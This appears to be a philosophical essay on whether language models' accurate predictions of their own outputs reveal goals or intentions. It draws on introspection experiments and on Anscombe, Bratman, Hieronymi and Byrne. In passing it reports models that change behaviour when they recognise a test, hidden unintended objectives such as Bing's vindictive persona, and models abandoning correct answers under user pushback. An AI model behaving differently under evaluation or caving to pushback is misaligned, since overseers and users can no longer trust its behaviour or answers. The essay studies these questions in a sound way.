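# Whether a language model's accurate predictions of its own outputs reveal its present goals or intentions

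## The question and the argument behind it

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Some language models can predict their own outputs. Given a description of a situation, they state what they would output, and they are right more often than chance. An accurate self-prediction of this kind looks like a sign of self-knowledge. In people, self-knowledge includes knowing what one wants and intends to do, but it is much less clear that self-knowledge in a language model includes anything similar.

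In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had models predict their answers to a range of short prompts. In one illustrative example, the prompt asks whether a company should charge customers for software updates. Option A is in favour ("Let's do it!") and option B calls the charge unnecessary. The model first sees this question as a hypothetical and has to say whether it would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option. It answers yes. Then, in a fresh conversation, it gets the original question and picks A.

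The forecast was right. What does an observer now know about what the model wants?

The observer knows at least which option the model picks when the question is worded this way. But it was the experimenters who labelled A the wealth-seeking option. The model may have picked A because it brings in more money, or because it tends to pick the first option, the one that sounds keener, or the letter A. If the model can anticipate its choice at all, it could correctly answer "yes" under any of these explanations, so the answer doesn't show whether the model is seeking money.

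### How a language model produces text

Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token. How it picks depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it draws at random in line with the probabilities. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that the probabilities exist whether or not anyone generates text from them, so a researcher can measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence about itself without generating that sentence.

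The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are called weights, and developers set them by training the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a narrower set of examples to improve it at a particular job. This stage comes later and needs far less computing power.

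The weights normally stay fixed while people use a trained model. The activations, which are the numbers the layers compute on the way from the text to the probabilities, change with every input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, describes how this works in the transformer, the usual design, in which each layer reads from a running record of numbers at every token position and adds to it before the next layer reads it.

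The context is all the text the model is working from at a given moment, including the instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. In the software example, the model forecasts and chooses with the same weights but in separate contexts, so it has no record of the forecast when it chooses. This makes the agreement between forecast and choice informative, because the model cannot have picked A just to stay consistent with its earlier "yes".

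Binder and colleagues score every prediction by running the model on the original prompt at temperature 0, working out the relevant property from the actual output, and comparing it with the prediction. They ask for a property (whether the number is even, what the second character is, whether this is the wealth-seeking option) because a model that had to predict its entire output could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply answer the prompt. They also don't let the model reason in writing before it predicts. They then compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the model's most common answer. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time, so a self-prediction score no better than that counts as a failure.

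Some researchers ask a model to predict rates instead of single answers. For example, in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ask a model how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for many academic subjects. They then compute the correlation between the forecast and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation near 0 would mean that the forecasts give almost no information about where the behaviour is more common.

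### Dispositions, goals and intentions

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, and a model may be disposed to pick option A even when nobody is prompting it.

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, so the system changes its methods when circumstances change. A model with the goal of enriching the company would pick A in the example, but it would switch to recommending free updates if it were told that the charge was driving customers away. A model merely disposed to pick A would still pick it.

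An intention is a commitment to a course of action that settles what to do, guides behavior and constrains further plans. A manager who intends to start charging for updates in March has stopped weighing whether to, and she will not sign a February contract that promises free updates. Philosophers disagree about what this commitment consists of, especially how it relates to the belief that one will act.

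A self-report is anything a model outputs about its own states, tendencies or aims. Self-predictions are self-reports that an experimenter can check by running the model. The statement "I want people to flourish" is also a self-report, but no single run of the model will confirm or refute it.

A present goal is one the model has when it makes the forecast, as opposed to one that would arise later, in the situation the forecast is about. Someone who has just finished breakfast can be nearly certain, and correct, that she will want lunch by one o'clock, even though she is not hungry now. Similarly, a model that correctly forecasts a wealth-seeking answer might reliably pursue money once a business question comes up, without pursuing it while it answers a question about itself.

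### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the inference from accurate self-prediction to present goals runs as follows.

1. Accuracy: the model's forecasts match its actual outputs more often than a guess at its most common answer would.
2. Access: the forecasts are accurate because the model uses information about its own states that an equally informed outsider cannot use.
3. Kind: the states in question are the goals or intentions behind the output.
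4. Time: the model has those goals or intentions when it makes the forecast.

Conclusion: the accurate forecasts reveal goals or intentions that the model has now.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. If any of them is false, the model may still have goals, but the accuracy of its predictions doesn't show that it does.

The accuracy premise is the easiest to test, and for many questions it is false or barely true. Blandfort and Pawar used nine sets of behavioural tests on models that included frontier models. When a model had only a description of the situation, the correlation between its forecasts and its behaviour averaged 0.04. It reached 0.24 when the model could see the exact test questions. Binder and colleagues obtained forecasts that beat a simple guessing baseline on some properties, though mostly after fine-tuning the models for the task.

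The access premise is about where the accuracy comes from. Philosophers speak of privileged access when a person stands in a special relation to her own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, since a person knows she is hungry without observing her own behaviour. For a language model, privileged access means information about its own states that it can use and an equally informed outsider cannot. The premise fails if the model predicts its outputs from evidence available to anyone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a model that could correctly report its own temperature setting after writing a sentence, but a different model given the same prompt and sentence inferred the setting equally well from the sentence's style.

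A model can also base its forecast on general knowledge of how AI systems behave. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the same test questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers tracked each model's behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself had, with a correlation of 0.28. Binder and colleagues try to rule out such sources by cross-prediction, in which a second model, trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour, makes the same forecasts. If the first model still predicts itself better than the second model does, that supports the access premise. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access so far as mixed.

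Even if the first two premises hold, the kind premise can be false in several ways. Binder and colleagues suspect that their models forecast by self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the output it would give and then derives the requested property from it. In their example, the prompt is the start of a sentence about the summits of a mountain. The model computes "Fuji" and reports "u" as the second character. Nobody would conclude that the model's goal was to produce a word with "u" in second place. If the model forecasts the wealth-seeking answer by the same procedure, it computes "A", identifies A as the option that makes money, and answers yes, without needing to refer to a goal. The forecast then provides information about the output but not about why the model gives it.

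A model might also report its preferences accurately by recalling stored facts about them, as a person may know that she is impatient because people have told her so for years. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this doubt about an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to give randomly set degrees of importance to the attributes of options. The models later reported those degrees fairly well, with correlations of about 0.5. But the fine-tuning may have planted a fact about their preferences alongside the preferences, and the models could have been retrieving that fact. To monitor its own preferences at work, a model would need a second-order representation, meaning a state that represents another of its states and does not merely vary with it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others,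 attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, and denies that the results demonstrate any explicit awareness of its own processing.

Foreseen side effects, which an agent expects from its action but does not aim at, are also a problem for the kind premise. The manager who charges for updates can predict that some customers will complain, though she does not intend them to. A model could likewise accurately predict that its answer will favour wealth without aiming for that result.

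Attributing goals to a language model is itself difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that with an animal, one can start from a short list of likely drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer its beliefs from its actions. There is no agreed list for language models. Several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone cares about, and there may be no fact of the matter about which combination the model has.

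The time premise fails if the goal arises only once the model is in the situation. The prompt about software updates casts the model as an adviser to a business, and that role may give the model its goal. But the forecasting question quotes the prompt in full, so the prompt might trigger the same states when the model forecasts as when it chooses. *Don't Ask* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a report made in one context applies in another. It cites a finding by Kocielnik and colleagues that whether self-reports predict behaviour depends on whether the two are elicited in the same context.

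### Why people want the conclusion

Someone who wants to know a model's goals can currently watch what it does or study its internals, but neither is satisfactory. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, and some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Studying the internals gives stronger evidence, and Barez and colleagues say it is most needed for things such as intents that are hidden from a model's outputs. But it takes a lot of computing power and researchers' time, and the explanations are often incomplete. Most methods for tracing a computation explain one token at a time, whereas a goal would presumably be visible only over a long stretch of output. Outsiders also often lack access to the model's activations.

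In October 2024, Binder and colleagues expressed the hope that people could simply ask a model about its beliefs, its picture of the world and its goals, instead of "painstakingly analyzing a model's internal workings". They have in mind objectives that a model's developers did not intend and would like to find before release, and they mention the vindictive persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They add, more speculatively, that a model's reports about its desires might bear on whether it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake.

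Some researchers treat a model's answers to hypothetical questions as evidence of what it intends. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model is asked, for example, which of two moral directions it would aim for if nobody were observing it. The stated purpose of the hypothetical wording is to encourage models to "reveal underlying intentional preferences".

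Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks have no practical application, since anyone who wants to know what a model does in one of these situations can simply run it. Forecasts would be more useful for situations that are hard to stage, such as the long tasks with many tools that Blandfort and Pawar have in mind. But for a question as short as the one about software updates, a forecast is useful only if it conveys something that the choice itself does not, most obviously the goal behind the choice. The argument then depends on the premises about kind and time, which comparing self-prediction with cross-prediction does not test. Binder and colleagues allow in a footnote that models may be able to predict their behaviour in concrete scenarios but unable to articulate their more general objectives by introspection.

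## Predicting an act and intending it

People use the same form of words to predict what they will do and to announce what they have decided to do. In *Intention*, G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) contrasts "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". Both sentences are about the speaker's own future and both may turn out true, but a speaker usually uses the first to predict what will happen to her and the second to express what she intends to do.

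The same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, uses the example "I am going to fail this exam". Suppose a student says this and a friend asks why. If she answers that she has failed every other exam in the class, she has given evidence that she will fail, and her remark was a prediction. If she answers that she wants to annoy her parents, she has given a reason that makes failing attractive to her, and her remark expressed an intention. Anscombe distinguishes the two by the kind of justification the speaker would offer. She thinks it useless to explain intention by introspection.

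Anscombe holds that a statement about one's own future expresses an intention when the question "Why?" applies to it as a request for the speaker's reason for acting. Speaks distinguishes this use of "Why?" from two others. Someone who says that the cafeteria is serving french fries may answer "Why?" by pointing to the sign, which is evidence. Someone who says that the lights went out may answer that a fuse blew, which is a cause. A man who walks out of a lecture may answer that he needs more coffee, which is his reason for acting. The question can apply in this last sense even if the speaker has little to say in reply. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer about taking a walk, but it would be a very odd one about being sick.

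Speaks considers a possible counterexample, in which the student explains that she will fail "because I always do what I want". Her explanation is evidence that she will fail only on the assumption that she wants to fail and intends to, so it doesn't make her remark a mere forecast.

Anscombe also allows that a person might say "I am not going to" to express an intention and, at the same time, "I am going to" to express a belief. Suppose a father has resolved to let his baby cry until it falls asleep. He says "I am not going to go in", and he means it. But based on the last six nights, he believes he will go in. If he does, his prediction was accurate, even though he intended the opposite when he made it.

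Forecasts and intentions also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe imagines a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would hardly correct it. If the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she is describing two ways of failing to know what happens, by misrecording and by misperforming.

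Experiments on self-prediction treat a model's statement as a record of its output, made in advance. Binder and colleagues mark a forecast wrong when it disagrees with the output, which is the proper way to score a forecast. But a reliable shopper's list of what he intends to buy will match his purchases just as well as the record kept by a detective who follows him, so a high score doesn't show whether the model has stated an intention or only made a prediction.

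### What an intention does

Anscombe identifies an intention by the reasons behind it, whereas the American philosopher Michael Bratman identifies it by how it later affects a person's thinking and actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes his account, in which intentions are the parts of plans. An intention involves a desire, but even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because she can want something more than anything else and still be deciding whether to do it. Once she forms the intention, she has settled the matter and tends not to reopen it. The intention controls what she does when the time comes, and until then it gives her further questions to think about.

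The manager who intends to start charging for software updates in March, for example, now has to work out how customers will pay and who will tell them. Her plan is partial, and she fills it in as March approaches. On Bratman's account, she must meet two rational requirements in doing so. One is means-end coherence. If she believes that she cannot charge anyone unless she decides to order a billing system, she cannot rationally keep both the plan and that belief without deciding to order it. The other is consistency. Her intentions should fit with each other and with her beliefs, which rules out the February contract.

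Bratman defends these demands on the grounds that planning lets people carry out projects that take months, coordinate with others who need to know what they will do, and decide in advance what to do when they won't be able to think clearly.

A woman may expect to oversleep tomorrow without having decided to, or even having considered whether to. Her expectation doesn't lead her to look for ways of oversleeping. She can also consistently set two alarms, which would make no sense if she intended to sleep in. Her forecast may be better founded than most people's intentions, but it doesn't function as an intention in any of these ways.

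Forecasts, like intentions, can rule out plans. Bratman requires intentions to fit with beliefs, so a woman who is certain that she will be asleep until ten cannot rationally plan to meet a friend at nine. But someone who intends to sleep until ten will take steps to protect her sleep, while someone who merely expects to will either try to wake earlier or arrange her morning around it.

Bratman's demands are controversial. He himself points out that a person may sensibly attempt two things she knows she cannot both achieve, hoping to manage one. If she intends to do each of them, her intentions conflict with her beliefs, so Bratman concludes that she intends only to try. Hugh McCann objects that this multiplies intention-like states. An alternative is to say that she does intend each and that the demand for consistency can be outweighed. Other philosophers deny that there are any such demands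 beyond a person's ordinary reasons for acting. This dispute is about how strictly reason requires planners to be consistent, and it gives no grounds for thinking that a forecast of oversleeping is a plan to oversleep.

People also act intentionally without planning ahead, as when a person waves to a friend she happens to see. A model's answer in a self-prediction test may be a single letter, and the lack of a plan behind it wouldn't prove that the answer had no purpose. But the forecast concerns an answer that the model is not yet giving, so if it expresses an intention at all, it expresses the kind Bratman describes, an intention for the future. A one-word forecast that matches a later one-word answer gives no information about whether the model has settled anything, looked for means or ruled anything out.

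### Whether I will and whether to

*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, draft, April 2026) distinguishes predicting an act from deciding on it by the question a person answers. A player may predict that she will lose a match or decide to throw it, and either way she ends up with the same view of the future, in which she loses. If she predicts the loss, she answers the question whether she will lose. Anyone could ask that about her or any other player, and the answer rests on evidence, such as her opponent's strength. If she decides to throw the match, she answers the question whether to lose, which isn't about a person in the same way and which nobody else can settle for her. Her reasons are whatever she takes to count in favour of losing, such as saving her strength for the next match.

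No amount of evidence about the first question answers the second. To show this, Hieronymi imagines a volunteer in a psychology experiment. Neuroscientists implant a chip in her brain that lets them control her thoughts, and they tell her that they will send her for a walk around campus at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will walk, but this prediction alone won't make her do it. If the scientists want her to walk intentionally, and not just to have her legs move, they must also make her decide to walk. Predicting that decision is not the same as making it. She will decide to walk because she takes something to be a reason for walking, not because the evidence shows that she is about to walk.

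So far this agrees with Anscombe. Hieronymi mainly argues against a further idea, inherited from Kant, that prediction and decision belong to separate "standpoints" and that a person must leave one to enter the other. On that view, someone who is certain what she will do cannot also be deciding whether to do it. Hieronymi thinks people combine the two all the time. A player may decide to throw the match partly because she predicts she would lose anyway. A person about to marry may be certain that she will go through with it, on the same grounds that her best friend is, and can still decide to do it.

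A defender of standpoints can reply that the bride is certain because she has in effect already decided. Hieronymi answers with the case of a woman who is certain she will adopt a child because her best friend is confident of it and she trusts her friend's judgement of her. "Yes, I know I will," she admits. But she hasn't made this momentous decision, because she does not yet see the reasons the way her friend expects she will. As she slowly comes to see them, her trust in her friend's prediction grows.

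If this state of mind is possible, it is a counterexample to the time premise of the four-step argument. The forecast is an accurate one about an intentional act, but the woman has not yet formed the intention. She already has the cares and values that will move her, which are what her friend has noticed. They may well be relevant, but she could have all of them and still not have decided.

Hieronymi also offers a more extreme case. A woman who struggles to keep up her morning walk pays the neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to walk every day at 7:30. One cold morning she loses her resolve and decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go. While on the couch, she correctly predicts a walk she has decided against. This case is harder to accept than the adoption case because she intends to stay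 in while certain that she won't, which violates Bratman's requirement that intentions fit with beliefs. Perhaps she has decided only to stay put for now. The adoption case avoids this problem because the woman in it has not made up her mind.

Hieronymi claims that forecasts and decisions can coexist, but there is also a limit to what a forecast can contribute to a decision. Stephen White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, discusses an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Suppose a person lying in bed wonders whether to get up, and judges that she will probably decide to stay. That probability gives her no reason to stay or to get up, since it is up to her whether to overturn it. White accepts the argument, but it covers only the choice she is making now. A forecast about how she will behave later can be a reason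 for what she does now.

### The gambler

White opens his paper with a man who treats his own decision as something to predict. The man has just come into a large sum of money, and when a friend asks what he plans to do with it, he says he will probably lose it all betting at the racetrack. She suggests saving it or repairing his house. He agrees that those would be better, but says she has missed his point, since he was only predicting what he will do and anyone who knows him would predict the same.

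White thinks something is wrong with this attitude, because the man speculates about what he will do even though the decision is his. White compares the attitude to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, a way of dodging responsibility for oneself. But the forecast may still be sound, since the man has good evidence and will probably be right.

The gambler is a closer parallel to a model predicting its own output than the person who is going to be sick, because he forecasts something he will do on purpose. At the track he will choose a horse, place a bet and presumably want to win. On White's description, he had no plan to gamble when he made the forecast. He had gambled windfalls away before and correctly expected to do it again. An observer who learned only that the forecast had come true and that he had gambled deliberately might wrongly conclude that he had already been planning it when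 he spoke.

The gambler is plausibly already drawn to the track, or his forecast would not be so safe. He is surely disposed to gamble when he has money, and he may want to gamble even while he agrees that he shouldn't. His accurate forecast is therefore some evidence of a present disposition, and perhaps of a present desire, but it is much weaker evidence of an intention. It also doesn't show that he has any special access to the desire, because by his own account he relies on what anyone who knows him could say.

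### Accurate forecasts of things nobody intends

When the gambler bets, he will at least intend to bet, but many accurate self-predictions are about things the person never intends, even as they happen.

Foreseen side effects are one such case. Anscombe describes a man who pumps water into a house's supply. In the version discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is paid to pump and carries on after he realises the water is poisoned. He can predict with near certainty that he will poison the people inside, but he neither wants nor intends to, since he is only doing his job. If the poison turned out to be harmless, he wouldn't look for a stronger one, as he would if their deaths were his goal.

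Philosophers disagree over how to describe what he does. The encyclopedia entry counts the poisoning as something he does intentionally, though he does not intend it. The man's reply is that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job of pumping. Anscombe denies that this is the kind of answer to "Why?" that marks an intentional action. Jeremy Bentham called results of this sort obliquely intentional, as opposed to directly intentional. None of this makes the man less responsible for the deaths. But the wider the sense of "intention", the less an observer learns from hearing that somebody has one. If every foreseen result counts as intended, a model that correctly predicts that its answer will be long, or will disappoint the user, thereby intends that result. Someone who wants to know what the model is trying to achieve needs the narrower sense.

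People can predict errors that they are trying to avoid. Hieronymi mentions people who expect to choke at the decisive moment of a game or to forget a password. A tennis player who says that she will double-fault on match point may be right, despite doing her best to get the serve in. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast how often they would give in to a user's pushback. A model that forecast this accurately could be aiming to please the user, or it could be aiming to give the correct answer but be bad at holding on to it. The accuracy of the forecast doesn't favour either explanation.

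Habits are less clear-cut, because a person may act on purpose each time she repeats one. White gives the example of someone who would like to ring her mother on Mother's Day. Their calls usually go badly, and she has good reason to predict that she will say something cruel. White suggests that she might do best not to ring. She may mean the remark when she makes it, but when she predicts it, she intends to be kind if she rings at all. An observer who inferred her present aims from her prediction would wrongly conclude that she intends to be cruel.

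This last example also shows why a forecast of one's own bad behaviour can be useful. Hieronymi calls using such a forecast "planning around" a decision one expects to make badly. She sees a kind of disunity in this, because the person now making the plans cannot count on the person who will carry them out. Such a person's forecasts differ systematically from her present intentions, and the better she knows her weaknesses, the more of her accurate forecasts will be about things she does not intend.

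### Intentions that do not come true

An inaccurate forecast also does not show that the speaker lacked the intention. A person can sincerely say that she is going to cross the road, then change her mind or be hit by a car as she steps off the kerb. Anscombe distinguishes two ways such a statement can be false. The speaker may have lied about what she intended, which counts against the intention, or she may have had the intention and not carried it out.

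People can also intend an act without confidently predicting it. Speaks retells a well-known example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and doesn't know whether he has succeeded until he checks. If all ten are legible, he made ten copies intentionally, although he would have been unwise to predict it. Speaks accepts that the example refutes the claim that people always know what they are intentionally doing. He favours Kieran Setiya's weaker claim that anyone who acts intentionally is doing at least one thing that he believes he is doing. The man meets this condition because he knows that he is writing.

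Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked Cornell University students some weeks before a charity flower sale whether they would buy at least one daffodil, and what share of other students would. Of those asked, 83% said they would buy one, and their average estimate for other students was 56%. After the sale, 43% reported having bought one. The students had overestimated their own buying by 40 percentage points and other students' by 13.

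Binder and colleagues' test for models can be applied to these students. Most of them did not buy a flower, so guessing "no" for everybody would have been right 57% of the time. If the same students answered both times, their own forecasts were right at most 60% of the time, and only if every buyer had predicted the purchase. At best, then, the students would have barely beaten the guessing baseline, and they may well have fallen below it. Nobody would infer from this that Cornell students have no intentions about how to spend their money, and a model's failure to beat such a baseline is likewise weak evidence that it has no goals.

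The study doesn't show how many students intended to buy a daffodil. The researchers asked what the students would do, and a student could answer by deciding, by considering her past behaviour or by thinking of herself as a generous person. One student who said yes may have decided to buy a flower and then forgotten her purse on the day. Another may have said yes only because she felt that people like her support charities. Both made the same wrong prediction, but only the first had intended to buy a flower. To tell them apart, a researcher would have had to ask whether they had decided to buy one, what for, and whether they had done anything to prepare, such as setting money aside.

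An article in The Psychologist (2014), the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes similar studies in which people forecast whether they would give to charity, cooperate with a stranger in an experiment or vote in an election. They consistently said they were more likely than their peers to do the right thing. Yet they forecast their peers' behavior more accurately than their own because, according to the article, they have a rough but sound idea of how people generally behave and don't apply it to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar's models did about as well when asked about capable AI agents in general as when asked about themselves. In both cases, knowing how people or AI systems generally behave can help a forecast more than anything the forecaster adds about itself.

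People's daffodil forecasts were least reliable in the cases where an intention, if they had one, should have helped. An intention normally makes a forecast more likely to come true, because people tend to do what they have decided to do. But an observer can infer an intention from a true forecast only after ruling out the other ways it could have come true, and there are many of these, as the gambler and the man at the pump show.

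All these cases treat intending to act and believing that one will act as different states. Marušić and Schwenkler deny this in *Intending is Believing*, where they hold that an intention is a belief, based on practical reasoning, about what one will do. Alex Byrne has proposed a rule for inferring "I intend to do this" from "I will do this".

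## Theories on which a belief about one's own future act can be an intention

Marušić and Schwenkler are among those who treat intentions as beliefs. Cognitivism about intention is the view that to intend an act is, at least in part, to believe that one will do it. If cognitivism is true, the belief that a model expresses when it forecasts its own output might itself be the intention behind that output. The premises about kind and time would then both be true, because the model would have the belief, and therefore the intention, when it made the forecast.

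Cognitivists count a belief about one's own future as an intention only if it meets further conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on intention. In 1989 David Velleman proposed that an intention is an expectation that makes itself come true. People want to know what they are doing, so a woman who expects to go for a walk has a motive to go, since staying at home would prove her wrong about herself. She also understands that her expectation works in this way. Kieran Setiya holds that an intention is a belief about what one is doing or going to do, and that this belief can guide and motivate action through one's practical thinking.

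Some of the evidence for cognitivism comes from how people talk. Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to go, but I might not". If intending to go includes believing that one will, the speaker is expressing doubt about something she has just implied she believes. The oddity suggests that cognitivism is right, but it could have other explanations.

Cognitivism also explains why plans have to be consistent. Suppose the manager intends to charge for software updates and knows that she can't do so without ordering a billing system. If her intention includes the belief that she will charge, and she doesn't believe that she will order the system, she is failing to draw an obvious conclusion from her beliefs. That already violates ordinary standards for reasoning about facts, so philosophers need no separate standard for plans. Michael Bratman objects that she could repair her beliefs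 without deciding anything, just by predicting that she will end up ordering the system, as she always does, whereas it seems that she ought to decide to order it.

### Intending while doubting success

A man who intends to post his bills on the way to work may know that he is forgetful, and so not believe that he will post them. Setiya himself gives a harder case, in which a patient recovering from paralysis tries to clench his fist behind his back, under an anaesthetic. The patient is clenching it on purpose, but he may not believe that he is. If these descriptions are right, people can intend acts that they don't expect to perform.

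Some cognitivists reply that the forgetful man intends only to try. But if he tried and failed, he would then have done everything he intended, which seems wrong. He may not even expect to try, because he can't try to post bills he has forgotten. Setiya suggests instead that forming an intention makes a person more confident that he will act than he would otherwise be. The forgetful man meets this weaker condition if deciding to post the bills raises his confidence from, say, 20% to 60%.

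On the weaker view, a model that gives itself a 40% chance of finishing a task may still intend to finish it. Low confidence would be poor evidence that the model lacks the intention, just as a false forecast is.

Grice raised a different worry, which he called "licensed wishful thinking". Someone who decides to take a walk usually has no prior evidence that she will take one, so if her decision is a belief, she has come to believe something because she wants it to be true. Velleman and Gilbert Harman reply that she has the evidence as soon as she decides, since she knows what she intends and that her intentions are usually effective. Critics compare her to someone who has no evidence that he can leap a great chasm but believes he can, knowing that the belief will enable him to. Setiya thinks the two cases may differ because the walker knows how to walk.

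These objections are about whether intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. Inferring an intention from a forecast requires the converse, that at least some beliefs about one's own future acts are intentions. It also requires a way to tell which beliefs those are.

### Beliefs that cause what they predict

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, imagines a scientist who makes a person's arm twitch by stimulating the muscles. The person sees the scientist about to do it again and correctly predicts another twitch, but she doesn't intend to twitch. Harman, Velleman and Setiya can explain why, because they hold that an intention represents itself as the cause of the act, and she thinks the scientist will cause the twitch.

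However, a person can believe that they will do something because they believe it, without intending to do it. Bratman describes a pessimistic actor who believes that he will stumble over his lines because he believes he will. He may be right, since worrying about his delivery spoils it, but he still intends to say the lines properly. Bratman has a related objection to Velleman's theory. If people generally tended to do what they expect themselves to do, someone who expected to trip over a step or mispronounce a word would be just as strongly motivated to do that.

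Ratoff tries to exclude the actor by requiring planning. On his account, a person intends an act if she believes that she will do it intentionally because this very belief puts rational pressure on her to do so, and the pressure works through planning. His example is a party guest who decides to tell a risqué joke, knowing that it will offend the prudish host. She expects to tell the joke because her belief that she will tell it makes her work out how. She also expects to offend the host, but that takes no further planning, just as the actor needs no plan in order to stumble.

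Ratoff's theory is unusually favourable to the idea that a system built to predict could have intentions. Most cognitivists include desires, or a kind of practical reasoning that isn't about evidence, but Ratoff wants to do without both. On his account, a person deciding what to have for lunch is predicting what she will have, based on evidence about what she tends to pursue. Once she predicts that she will eat a burrito, she plans by explaining that future event as if it had already happened, inferring its most likely causes. She will walk to the food truck, so she will move her legs, and the inference ends in unconscious predictions about her muscles, which make the muscles contract.

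But even on this theory, an accurate forecast isn't enough. The model would need a belief about how its own belief will affect it, and the belief would have to start it planning. Correctly answering "yes" when asked whether it would pick the wealth-seeking option shows neither. Harman, Setiya, and Marušić and Schwenkler instead distinguish intentions from other beliefs by how the belief was formed. In their view, the guest's belief that she will tell the joke is an intention because she reached it by weighing reasons for telling it, while her belief that the host will be offended is a prediction she inferred from evidence. To apply their test, a researcher would have to know how the model arrived at its forecast, which a record of how often its forecasts come true doesn't show.

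### From "I will" to "I intend to"

Even if cognitivism is false, and believing one will act is never the same as intending to, the belief might still be a good guide to the intention. In his half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), Alex Byrne argues that it is.

Byrne starts from a remark by Gareth Evans. If someone asks a woman whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she thinks about world politics rather than looking inside herself for a belief. If she concludes that there will be a war, she can report that she believes it. Byrne treats this as an inference from a premise about the world to a conclusion about her mind. The conclusion is true whenever she draws it, even though a coming war is hardly evidence of what anyone believes, because nobody can reason from a premise without believing it. This holds even if the premise is false and she got it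 from a fortune-teller.

It is less obvious what a person could look at in the world to find out what she intends. Byrne considers and rejects the answer that she looks for the best option. Someone mixing a drink may know that she intends to pour the vodka before the orange juice, although she thinks the other order would be just as good. He proposes this pattern instead, with the premise above the conclusion:

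> I will φ
>
> I intend to φ

Byrne describes an inference from "I will do this" to "I intend to do this", which he calls the bouletic schema, after a Greek verb for willing. For example, a person who has just decided to go to a dinner party thinks "I will go" and concludes that she intends to go. Byrne doubts that she first notices her intention and then predicts from it that she will go. Suppose she often fails to do what she intends. An observer who knew this would hesitate to predict that she will go, even if he knew of her intention. She has the same evidence but doesn't hesitate, which suggests that she isn't relying on it.

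As it stands, the schema would lead a runner who knows that he will wear down his trainers in a marathon to the absurd conclusion that he intends to. Byrne considers changing the premise to "I will intentionally φ" but decides against it, because a person can intend to do something unintentionally. She might intend to trip by accident, and walk along looking at the sky to bring it about. He proposes instead that a person won't draw the inference if she thinks that her belief about what she will do rests on good evidence. The runner believes that his shoes will wear down because he has evidence that they will, so he doesn't conclude that he intends to wear them down.

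Sarah Paul rejects this account in *The transparency of intention* (2015). One of her objections, listed in a handout from an MIT seminar on self-knowledge (2015), is that people often mention an intention precisely when they would not say that they are going to act, as in "I intend to get gas on my way home, although I might forget." A driver who says this knows what she intends without having a firm "I will" to reason from.

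Paul also argues that Byrne's treatment of side effects is circular. The runner's evidence that his shoes will wear down is that he intends to run and that running wears out shoes. He would then have to know which he intends, the running or the wear on his shoes, before he could use Byrne's rule to find out. Byrne could reply that the runner can reason from "I will run" instead of "I intend to run". The runner would find that his belief about the shoes rests on his belief about the run, which doesn't rest on further evidence of that kind.

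Her remaining objection is harder to answer. An anxious person may think "I'm going to trip and fall" with no evidence. If they realise they have none, Byrne's condition allows them to conclude that they intend to fall.

Paul proposes instead that people often learn what they intend from their decisions. A decision is a conscious event, such as saying to oneself "I'll go", and it can create a commitment just as saying "I promise" creates a promise. The decision gives the person evidence, normally unavailable to others, of what they intend. A long history of not following through on decisions can outweigh that evidence.

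*Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection* (Byrne, 2025) quotes and answers a further objection from Matthew Boyle. Like Anscombe, Boyle separates the "will" that expresses an intention ("I will walk to work tomorrow") from the "will" that merely predicts ("I will trip and break my leg tomorrow"). He thinks a person can reasonably move to "I intend to" only from the first use, and that anyone using "will" that way already has some awareness of her intention. Byrne replies that what she believes is the same in both uses, and only the belief's role differs. If he has decided to go shopping, he will use the belief that he will go to plan how to catch the bus, but he won't use it in the same way if he expects his wife to force him to go at gunpoint. Byrne thinks he can treat the two beliefs differently without being aware of any intention.

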